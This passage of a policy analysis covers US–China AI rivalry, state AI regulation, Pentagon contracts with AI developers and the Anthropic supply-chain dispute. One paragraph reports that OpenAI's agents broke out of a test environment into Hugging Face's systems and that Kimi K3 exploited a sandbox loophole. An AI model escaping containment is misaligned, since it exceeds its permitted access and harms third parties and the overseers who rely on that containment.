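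Abiri argues that rules need not cause delay, citing cases in which they sped things up. IBM reported that common standards on the origin of data cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 per cent. A British scheme for testing financial products under supervision shortened authorisation by 40 per cent. The median review time for new American drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress began reforming the process in 1992.

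These examples are weak evidence about frontier AI. The British and American cases compare one form of regulation with another, so they cannot show that approval is faster than no approval. A survey he presents as early evidence on AI regulation asked investors about digital assets. He also reports a case that counts against his argument. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks bearing a disproportionate share.

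His evidence is more useful against Cruz's warning about European-style rules. The law scholar Anu Bradford, whom he cites, attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. She accepts that digital regulation imposes costs, especially on smaller companies.

The delay also depends on how much a rule adds to what companies already do. Wiener said that SB 1047 asked large developers to do "what they've already committed to doing", which would mean little extra work. But the Chamber of Commerce objected mainly to the parts of the bill that went beyond the voluntary commitments, such as legal liability. A company that already runs the required tests may still hold back a model if a court could later find the tests inadequate. Newsom vetoed the bill, so it is unknown how often this would have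 happened.

### What China's rules cover

David Sacks, who blamed Biden's executive order for holding back American companies, wrote that China would "obviously not" do the same to its own. But China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. While China was drafting them that May, many people in the American technology industry saw its early regulation as an advantage for the United States because they expected it to slow Chinese developers, according to Axios' *China races ahead of U.S. on AI regulation* (2023).

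Chinese regulators softened the rules before they took effect, dropping a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that outputs be accurate. Taipei Times (2024) took the changes as a sign that the regulators were willing to work with the industry. The law scholar Angela Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

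China's rules have delayed some products. Abiri cites Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot, which regulators held up for roughly six months, as proof that Chinese companies face real constraints. He also reports that most leading Chinese models passed within weeks once the paperwork was standard, and uses this to show that oversight need not cause delay. Both can be true if the delays came mostly at the start. By March 2025, 346 services had completed registration.

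The table compares China's rules with two American bills.

| | China's Interim Measures (2023) | California's SB 1047 (2024) | FRONTIER Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Developers of the largest models that do business in California | Developers training models above 10^26 operations |
| Main subjects | Algorithm filings, security assessments, content in line with "core socialist values" | Tests for catastrophic risk, ability to shut models down, liability | Risk transparency, outside audits, incident reporting |
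| Status | In force | Vetoed | Bill under revision |

China's rules deal mainly with what the public sees, and a model that a company uses only internally falls outside them. A 2023 commentary on Fox News noted that China regulated commercial and public AI but not military AI, while the United States did the reverse. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* reports that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, raises the question of whether AI's "self-accelerating trend" could exceed human control. The framework is a policy document and, unlike the 2023 measures, does not bind companies. Chinese developers are therefore regulated, but the rules they face are not equivalent to SB 1047.

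OpenAI's point about enforcement is partly right, since California has little power over DeepSeek, whose open-weight models anyone can download. Wiener replied that his bill covered everyone doing business in the state, but that applies only to Chinese companies that sell there. But escaping a law is an advantage only to the extent that complying with it is burdensome, so the difficulty of enforcing a rule against Chinese companies is not enough to show that the rule would make the United States lose its lead.

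### Would a lost lead stay lost?

Abiri argues that the American lead won't last, because the gap has closed so fast. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test. In 2024 the United States attracted $109 billion in private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion, and had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. He says rivals can still catch up because of cheaper training, published models and researchers who change jobs. Some of the narrowing may come from the tests, since scores bunch together when the best models approach full marks.

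Abiri's figures end in February 2025, and later results look different. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026. According to SiliconANGLE, Xiaomi said that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, then the leading open-weight model, scored 46.3. These scores are not comparable with Abiri's percentages and leave out closed Chinese models, but they do not suggest that the two countries were level. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. Thorbecke treats China as perhaps months behind.

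The American lead grew after a year in which the states enacted 131 AI laws. That does not prove that rules are harmless, and it is a weak test of what a strict safety law would do, because many of those laws had nothing to do with frontier models.

Critics of the China argument also disagree about the US lead. *Regulate or Compete?* concludes that the United States is far enough ahead to adopt guardrails even if they stifle innovation. Abiri thinks the lead is too short-lived to justify giving up safety. Supporters of racing can reply that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, so a country stays ahead only while it keeps advancing. If so, a rule that delays each release by three weeks shortens the lead by about three weeks, and the question is how much that matters.

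### Does the lead outweigh the harm?

Abiri weighs a short lead against the risks of getting it over three time horizons, taken from Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023: first misinformation and cyberattacks, then biological weapons, and finally systems that nobody controls. He argues that at each stage, capabilities developed without safeguards soon spread to adversaries, so haste creates the dangers it was meant to prevent. He also cites an opposing report in which the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that the first country to lead in AI would gain compounding advantages that others could not overcome. If advantages compound like this, even three weeks could matter a great deal, but nobody has yet seen whether they do.

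In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule requiring stronger containment during tests might have slowed OpenAI, but it would also have protected other companies. Chinese models can cause similar problems. Frontier Security, a US company, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had exploited a loophole in its sandbox during cybersecurity testing. American rules cannot prevent accidents in Chinese laboratories, but they would reduce the danger of accidents at the most advanced developers, most of which are American.

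## Military contracts and state backing for AI companies

Rivalry with China also affects what the US government buys and builds. A government that wants to stay ahead can give AI companies military contracts, quicker permits and help in selling abroad. Giving these to only some developers changes their positions in the race between companies. Several American developers had to drop their own rules against selling widely to the military before doing so.

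### How the companies loosened their limits on military work

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned using its technology for "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the company had removed those words. The new policy still prohibited harming people and developing weapons. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024) quotes a spokesperson saying the change was meant to provide clarity. OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and it was unclear whether the old policy allowed this work.

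OpenAI also had a commercial reason to change the policy. Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that a narrower ban could open the lucrative defence market to the company, because analysts could use its models to interpret data or write code without building any weapons. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said the new wording was vague and left open how OpenAI would enforce it.

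OpenAI's explanation in January 2024 did not mention foreign rivals, but its later ones did.

| Date | OpenAI's position on military use | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | No weapons development or harm to people, but other national security work allowed | Clarity about projects such as the one with DARPA |
| October 2024 | Same prohibitions, with a formal review of each proposed partnership | Democracies should lead in AI, which can help deter adversaries |
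| February 2026 | Classified military use for "all lawful purposes", with three exclusions | Potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems |
| 2026 principles | Offensive operations and targeting not ruled out, but people must exercise judgement over the use of force | Accountable governments, not companies, should decide how states use AI |

OpenAI (2024) published the October statement on the day the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI. This order of events suggests that the race between states gave OpenAI a justification for a change it had already made. It does not prove that the justification was insincere, since a short statement to a journalist may leave out some of a company's reasons.

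Meta and Google cited international competition from the start. The licence for Meta's open-weight Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Meta exempted US agencies and defence contractors. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, argued that democracies would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta's ban had not stopped them, so it mostly restrained American users who respected the licence.

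After employee protests in 2018, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted these commitments in February 2025. In a blog post published with the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI.

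By then OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were all open to some defence work, so Google's limits were losing it business that its competitors could take. Either rivalry between the United States and China or competition between the companies could explain why Google changed its policy, and the public statements do not show which mattered more.

### The July 2025 awards

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a series of steps with little supervision. Each company could receive less than the maximum. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), the four companies would compete for individual orders.

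*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis for tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, so they show the kind of work the companies agreed to do more clearly than what the companies delivered.

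The awards were small compared with the companies' other income. Anthropic put its annualised revenue, the latest month's income multiplied by twelve, at just over $5 billion in August 2025. The full $200 million, paid in a single year, would have been about 4 per cent of that. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. The same $200 million would be about 0.3 per cent of that. OpenAI's award ran for two years, which halves its yearly value.

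A military contract can still benefit a company beyond the payments, by giving it access to officials and to problems that outsiders do not see. When the CDAO announced the awards, it said they would help the companies understand national security needs. OpenAI later said that its engineers with security clearances would work alongside government staff, and that it would join a Pentagon working group of AI developers, cloud companies and officials. Members of such a group can influence the department's rules for buying AI.

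Security approval requirements also keep competitors out. The Pentagon rates computing systems by "impact level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and levels 6 and 7 cover classified networks. A developer without approval at the level a contract requires cannot compete for it, however good its model is. This is one reason OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 to simplify the Pentagon's security reviews, which it said could delay AI projects for months.

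Contracts also reassure investors and other customers. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that the Pentagon chose the start-up Reflection AI for classified work in May 2026, before the company had released a model. Reflection was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of $25 billion at the time. A spokeswoman said Reflection's agreement set a precedent for how AI companies could work across the US government. Nobody has measured how much a Pentagon contract adds to a company's valuation.

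A government may also protect an AI company it relies on, but this is less certain. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, even though Anthropic's Claude was one of the few models available on classified systems, mainly through Maven, a military data platform run by the contractor Palantir.

### Expansion onto military networks

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026. All three were approved for sensitive unclassified data. Google was therefore the platform's only supplier for more than eight months, during which many Pentagon employees got used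 to Gemini.

Classified work developed separately. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks at the end of February 2026. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies would supply their technology for "lawful operational use" on networks at levels 6 and 7, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release from the War Department (the name Trump gave the Defense Department by executive order).

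The Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). An official told the newspaper that some companies already had active contracts while others had only agreed to sign one. The announcement therefore does not show how much military revenue had grown since the July 2025 awards.

### When one company sets limits

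If a company refuses certain military work and a competitor will do it, the military still gets a similar service, and the company that refused loses the revenue and influence. Companies that expect this have less reason to refuse.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how quickly the government can replace an AI supplier. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on a Friday night, just after the government had cut Anthropic off (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters that by September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other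 suppliers, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Michael also said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model. He was defending his own decision, and the Pentagon has not published a comparison.

OpenAI says it kept the limits Anthropic wanted. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses OpenAI won't support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI argues that its agreement has more safeguards than Anthropic's original contract. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, controls the software that checks for misuse, and involves its own security-cleared staff. Autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which the agreement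 doesn't cover.

The contract language is weaker than that list. The Pentagon may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", which repeats existing requirements without adding a ban. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing those laws and policies later.

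Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. He argued that gaps in existing law let the government, for example, analyse Americans' data that it has bought commercially. On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition to the agreement that prohibits surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, but only if it is deliberate. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. In July Warren asked whether the Pentagon's contracts allowed "incidental" monitoring.

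The new language came days after the agreement, while OpenAI was facing criticism for signing it. That criticism, and perhaps the risk of losing customers or staff, may have pushed OpenAI towards stricter terms, while the Pentagon could use competition between suppliers to resist them. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would put pressure on Anthropic to drop its objections. Michael gave another reason for using several suppliers, which may also have played a part. He said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading company can change from month to month.

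OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. A common minimum would weaken the Pentagon's leverage over suppliers, because no company could win a contract by accepting weaker limits. But Michael told CNBC that guardrails were "negotiable" with each company. Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical, which the announcement did not make clear.

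Google's employees had less influence than in 2018, when Google let a Pentagon contract lapse after they protested. In the week before the May announcement, hundreds of them asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work, but Google signed. The greater number of competitors could explain the difference, but so could the smaller protest or a change in management's views.

Competition could also affect how developers train models for the military. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon released a contract document with a clause in which it asked for a version of the AI with "minimal refusal rates". Developers train AI models to refuse some requests, so the clause would have meant relaxing those limits for one customer.

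OpenAI said that the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but whether OpenAI agreed to it is disputed.

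### The case for and against military work

The main argument for military work, which OpenAI makes in its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, is that democratic governments need access to powerful AI, both to defend themselves and to understand the technology well enough to regulate it. OpenAI also argues that unelected companies should not decide how a democracy defends itself, and that democracies should not go without these tools while their adversaries use them. If AI gives armies a large advantage, a refusal by American companies could weaken deterrence without slowing China.

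Supporters also expect AI to make public servants more productive. The War Department said that GenAI.mil had cut many tasks "from months to days" and that 1.3 million people had used it in five months. Warren objected that the Pentagon had offered only usage figures as evidence of success, and a count of users doesn't show whether their work improved. Officials who spoke anonymously to DefenseScoop, a news site, had mixed experiences. One requires staff to run their work through AI at least once before presenting it. Another pays for Claude at home and said he or she could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems, because the military platform lacked features such as tools for building agents.

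Critics object mainly to the secrecy and the kind of work involved. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher whom Biddle quotes, said that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The Google employees warned that, because the work is classified, harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. OpenAI relies on technical checks and cleared staff to detect misuse, but it accepts in its principles that its view of highly sensitive work "may appropriately be limited". Outside oversight would then matter more, but Warren complained that the Pentagon had not told even Congress what the contracts allow.

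Military work by AI companies can also intensify the race between states. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, Patell and Guest (2026) note that Chinese military researchers already treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo as an extension of American state power. They also cite the July 2025 awards as evidence of the US government's interest in buying AI for military use. Foreign governments may believe that AI companies and the US government have close links even if those links are weak.

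If so, Beijing may read every strong American model release as a military development and respond by pushing its own developers to go faster. Patell and Guest warn that such fears could lead foreign governments to develop and deploy AI more recklessly or, in the extreme case, to start a preventive war. They are uncertain whether AI could give any country the overwhelming advantage that would justify these fears. Michael's stated aim for the May agreements, "an unfair advantage and absolute decision superiority", is unlikely to ease them.

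### Stargate and help with data centres

Besides buying AI, the government can help companies build the infrastructure for it. On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate at the White House. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle planned to spend up to $500 billion over four years on data centres in the United States. Private investors would fund the project, and Trump promised to use emergency powers to help with electricity. Construction had already begun at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, when Trump endorsed the project.

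By October 2025, OpenAI said it had announced six sites, with plans for nearly seven gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Companies can delay or cancel such projects if financing or demand falls short.

Several federal policies helped AI companies. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to speed up permits for large data centres and to make federal land available for them. In a letter to the White House that October, OpenAI welcomed other measures the government had already taken and asked for more.

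| Type of help | What the government had done | What OpenAI asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Extended a tax credit for chip factories | Extend it to AI servers, data centres and grid equipment |
| Electricity | Energy Department proposed standard rules for connecting large users to the grid | A national target for new capacity and faster construction of power lines |
| Permits | July 2025 order on data centres | Shorter reviews under clean air, clean water and environmental laws |
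| Finance | Invested in a producer of rare earths | Grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of key parts |
| Secure computing | Signed a prototype contract with OpenAI | The "Classified Stargate" data centres |

The measures in the middle column mostly covered a whole industry, so they gave OpenAI little advantage over Google or Microsoft. They can still speed up the race between companies, because each large developer can build more and has to assume that its competitors will do the same. Small developers gain less from faster permits for data centres that they cannot afford to build.

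The Classified Stargate that OpenAI requested would have helped it compete with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which sell classified cloud services. OpenAI would have supplied the infrastructure as well as the models. It wrote that the project would let the government operate outside the "constraints" of hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies.

### The argument over a federal backstop

On 5 November 2025, nine days after OpenAI sent that letter, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help finance the company's computing. Under such a guarantee, taxpayers would cover lenders' losses if OpenAI failed, although the profits would go to private investors. Lenders would therefore charge less interest, and OpenAI could build more for the same cost.

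Friar soon said she had chosen the wrong word and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier developers, so if one failed, others would take its place. Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, although it had discussed loan guarantees for building American chip factories.

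OpenAI's October letter is broadly consistent with Altman's account. In it, OpenAI requested loan guarantees for manufacturers but not for its own data centres. It also asked for the tax credit to cover data centres, arguing that this would lower the cost of capital and make early investment less risky. A tax credit shifts part of the cost of construction to taxpayers, but it is not a bailout, since the government doesn't promise to pay lenders if a company fails. OpenAI had therefore sought public help with its financing even though it rejected a guarantee.

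The episode is evidence against the claim that Washington had made OpenAI a full national champion. The government praised the company, bought from it and eased its construction plans, but publicly refused to save it from failure. Investors might still expect a rescue if OpenAI's failure seemed likely to benefit China. That expectation could lower the company's borrowing costs even without a formal promise, although its effect would be hard to separate from that of investors' confidence in the business.

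### Selling American AI abroad

In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export American AI. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government offers the ones it chooses diplomatic support and access to federal financing. One stated aim of the order is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Each sale helps the United States in its rivalry with China by tying the buyer to American technology. It also helps the companies that make it against their competitors, who lose the sale and would find it harder to win the customer later because switching would be expensive.

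OpenAI had started a similar programme, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025. The company helps governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs, and asks partners to invest in Stargate in the United States. OpenAI's document on the programme's approach to security lists three principles: to extend "our technology leadership", to build an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the most advanced infrastructure in America. These principles make the company's growth abroad and American foreign policy sound like a single project.

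A partnership can serve American strategy without promoting democracy. The first partner country OpenAI announced was the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy in which political parties are illegal. A large data centre there gives OpenAI capital and customers and may keep the country from relying on Chinese suppliers, but it does little for democracy. OpenAI's later principles acknowledge that some important American partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", and say that strategic alignment may count in such cases but should not settle the question by itself.

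### The Intel stake as a comparison

The US government went much further with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 per cent, without a board seat, in return for $8.9 billion in grants that it had awarded to the company but not yet paid. The stake gave the government a direct financial interest in Intel's success, which it did not get from its contracts with OpenAI or its help with data centres.

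Intel is much harder to replace than any one AI developer. It is the only American-owned company that both designs and makes advanced processors, and most of the world's leading chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. If Intel failed, the United States would depend even more on foreign factories. Sacks rejected a bailout, arguing that American AI developers could replace one another, and the Pentagon later replaced Anthropic with several competitors in a few months. As long as developers remain replaceable, the government can support the industry without protecting any particular one. If one developer moved far ahead of the others, the government would find it harder to let it fail.

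## Whether companies steer the state or the state enlists companies

In 2025 the White House gave AI developers much of what they had asked for, which looks like an industry directing the state. But in February 2026 the Pentagon seemed to be trying to command the industry when it set out to exclude one of those developers from military work for not accepting the government's terms.

### What capture and enlistment predict

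An industry can capture public policy, shaping it to serve its interest, without bribery or bad faith. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and use it for their benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Officials may also come to share an industry's views because they depend on it for information or used to work in it. Appeals to national security make capture easier, since outsiders cannot check classified claims and few politicians want to look weak on China.

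Enlistment starts from the state's aims, and officials use contracts, pressure or law to make companies serve them, willingly or not.

When companies and officials want the same things, friendly meetings, contracts and talk of a race with China are to be expected whether companies steer the state or the state enlists them. The two accounts make different predictions when a policy would cost companies money or control. Officials drop the policy if companies have captured the state, but if the state has enlisted the companies, they comply, and any that refuse are penalized. Timing is weaker evidence. If companies have captured the state, a policy should appear in their requests before it appears in official documents.

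AI companies also have competing interests. A government that punishes Anthropic, for example, may help OpenAI.

### How the race became official policy

People from the technology industry helped write the race with China into official American documents. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz, then chief executive of Oracle, and senior researchers from Microsoft and Google. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It proposed raising federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, staying two generations ahead of China in chips, and restricting exports of chipmaking equipment.

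Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sell cloud computing to the government and would gain if it spent more on AI, which is consistent with capture. But members of Congress chose most of the commissioners, and Congress had good reason to want people who understood the technology. The controls on chipmaking equipment that followed in October 2022 also reduced American manufacturers' sales in China. None of those manufacturers had a seat on the commission, so its industry members were recommending controls that would reduce other companies' sales.

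The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the Manhattan Project proposal in November 2024, as the first recommendation in its annual report. The commission wanted Congress to authorise multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. One member, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive, and Trump later gave him a senior post in the State Department.

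Some of the best-known advocates of competing with China rejected a Manhattan Project for AGI. In March 2025 Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that it would provoke China into sabotage or a crash programme of its own. Trump compared his Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but it applies AI to scientific research at the Energy Department's laboratories and leaves companies in charge of building frontier models. Companies have therefore received public support without the state control that the original Manhattan Project involved.

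Trump's executive order of 23 January 2025 made American "dominance" in AI the goal without naming China, and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan. They published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July, with more than 90 measures to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and spread American technology abroad. Under the plan, agencies were also to buy language models only from developers whose systems were free of "top-down ideological bias", and officials were to explore ways of checking where advanced chips end up. The purchasing rule served the administration's politics more than any developer's business, and Nvidia opposed building tracking into its chips.

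### OpenAI's requests and the government's response

OpenAI sent its five requests to the White House in March 2025, between the executive order and the Action Plan. The table compares them with what the government had done by November 2026.

| OpenAI's request | What the government did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state laws and protection from liability | The Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Trump then ordered lawsuits against them. Congress had passed neither preemption nor liability protection. | Partly granted |
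| Export rules with more countries in the top tier, no caps for them, and a global ban on Huawei's chips | The Commerce Department dropped the whole diffusion rule in May 2025, including the tiers, and warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law. | Partly granted |
| Protection for training on copyrighted work as fair use | Trump said AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article they use, but the courts still decide. | Not granted |
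| Tax credits, loans and faster permits for infrastructure | Trump ordered faster permits and opened federal land to data centres. The White House ruled out a federal bailout. | Partly granted |
| Faster adoption of AI by government | The Pentagon signed contracts with four developers. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, offered them ChatGPT for $1 each for a year. | Granted |

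Some of the matches in the table would have occurred even if nobody in the White House had read OpenAI's letter, because the request for comments had already named dominance as the goal. The table is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's influence than it first appears.

Who came first also depends on the starting date. If the account begins in January 2025, the U.S. government spoke first and the companies followed. If it begins with Schmidt's commission in 2021 or Zuckerberg's notes in 2018, people from industry were making the argument years before Trump's order. If it begins in 2017, the Chinese government came first. Companies and governments had both been using the idea for years, so nobody can identify its source, and the specific requests are more informative than the slogan.

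Preemption is the most likely case of companies influencing policy. Trump's January order did not mention state laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for preemption in March, and House Republicans proposed the ten-year ban two months later. But opponents of state regulation had already called for a federal framework during the 2024 fight over SB 1047, so the companies' letters may have strengthened an existing idea. The companies also could not get the ban through the Senate.

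Export policy gives weaker evidence of OpenAI's influence. Trump's officials had their own reason to scrap the diffusion rule because it was Biden's, and Nvidia and Oracle had attacked it more fiercely than OpenAI, which wanted to keep the rule's tiers. On copyright, OpenAI faced another well-organised industry. More than 400 actors, musicians and directors wrote to the White House in March 2025 to oppose any weakening of copyright, and AI companies received encouragement but no new law.

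### People who move between industry and government

Several officials responsible for AI policy came from companies with an interest in it. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. David Sacks was a venture capitalist, and the White House gave him waivers from conflict-of-interest rules that let him work on AI policy while he and his firm kept some of their technology investments.

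Former officials also joined AI companies. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, went to Anthropic to lead its national security work. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Andrew Bosworth of Meta.

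These moves give companies access and give the government expertise it could not easily hire at public salaries, but they do not reliably predict what officials will decide. Sacks rejected a bailout that would have helped the industry he came from. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, led the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic. Dean Ball, who helped write the Action Plan as a White House adviser, later backed Anthropic in court. An official's former employer is a reason to examine his decisions, but the decisions are better evidence of whose interests he serves.

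### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Before the dispute, the government trusted Anthropic with sensitive work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

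In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. Amodei told Michael by email that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every Pentagon AI contract to include an "any lawful use" clause, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand.

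Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in California, noted that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

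Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would have covered Amazon and Google, which hold military contracts, invest in Anthropic and host Claude on their clouds. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had cut off access to Anthropic's products.

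The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agencies across the government a similar power. In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael warned of hidden "backdoors" in Claude and complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

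#### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin blocked the measures that month while the case went on, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had imposed the penalties without giving it a chance to respond. By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could access a model already installed on military systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from whomever it liked, but not to punish a supplier for disagreeing.

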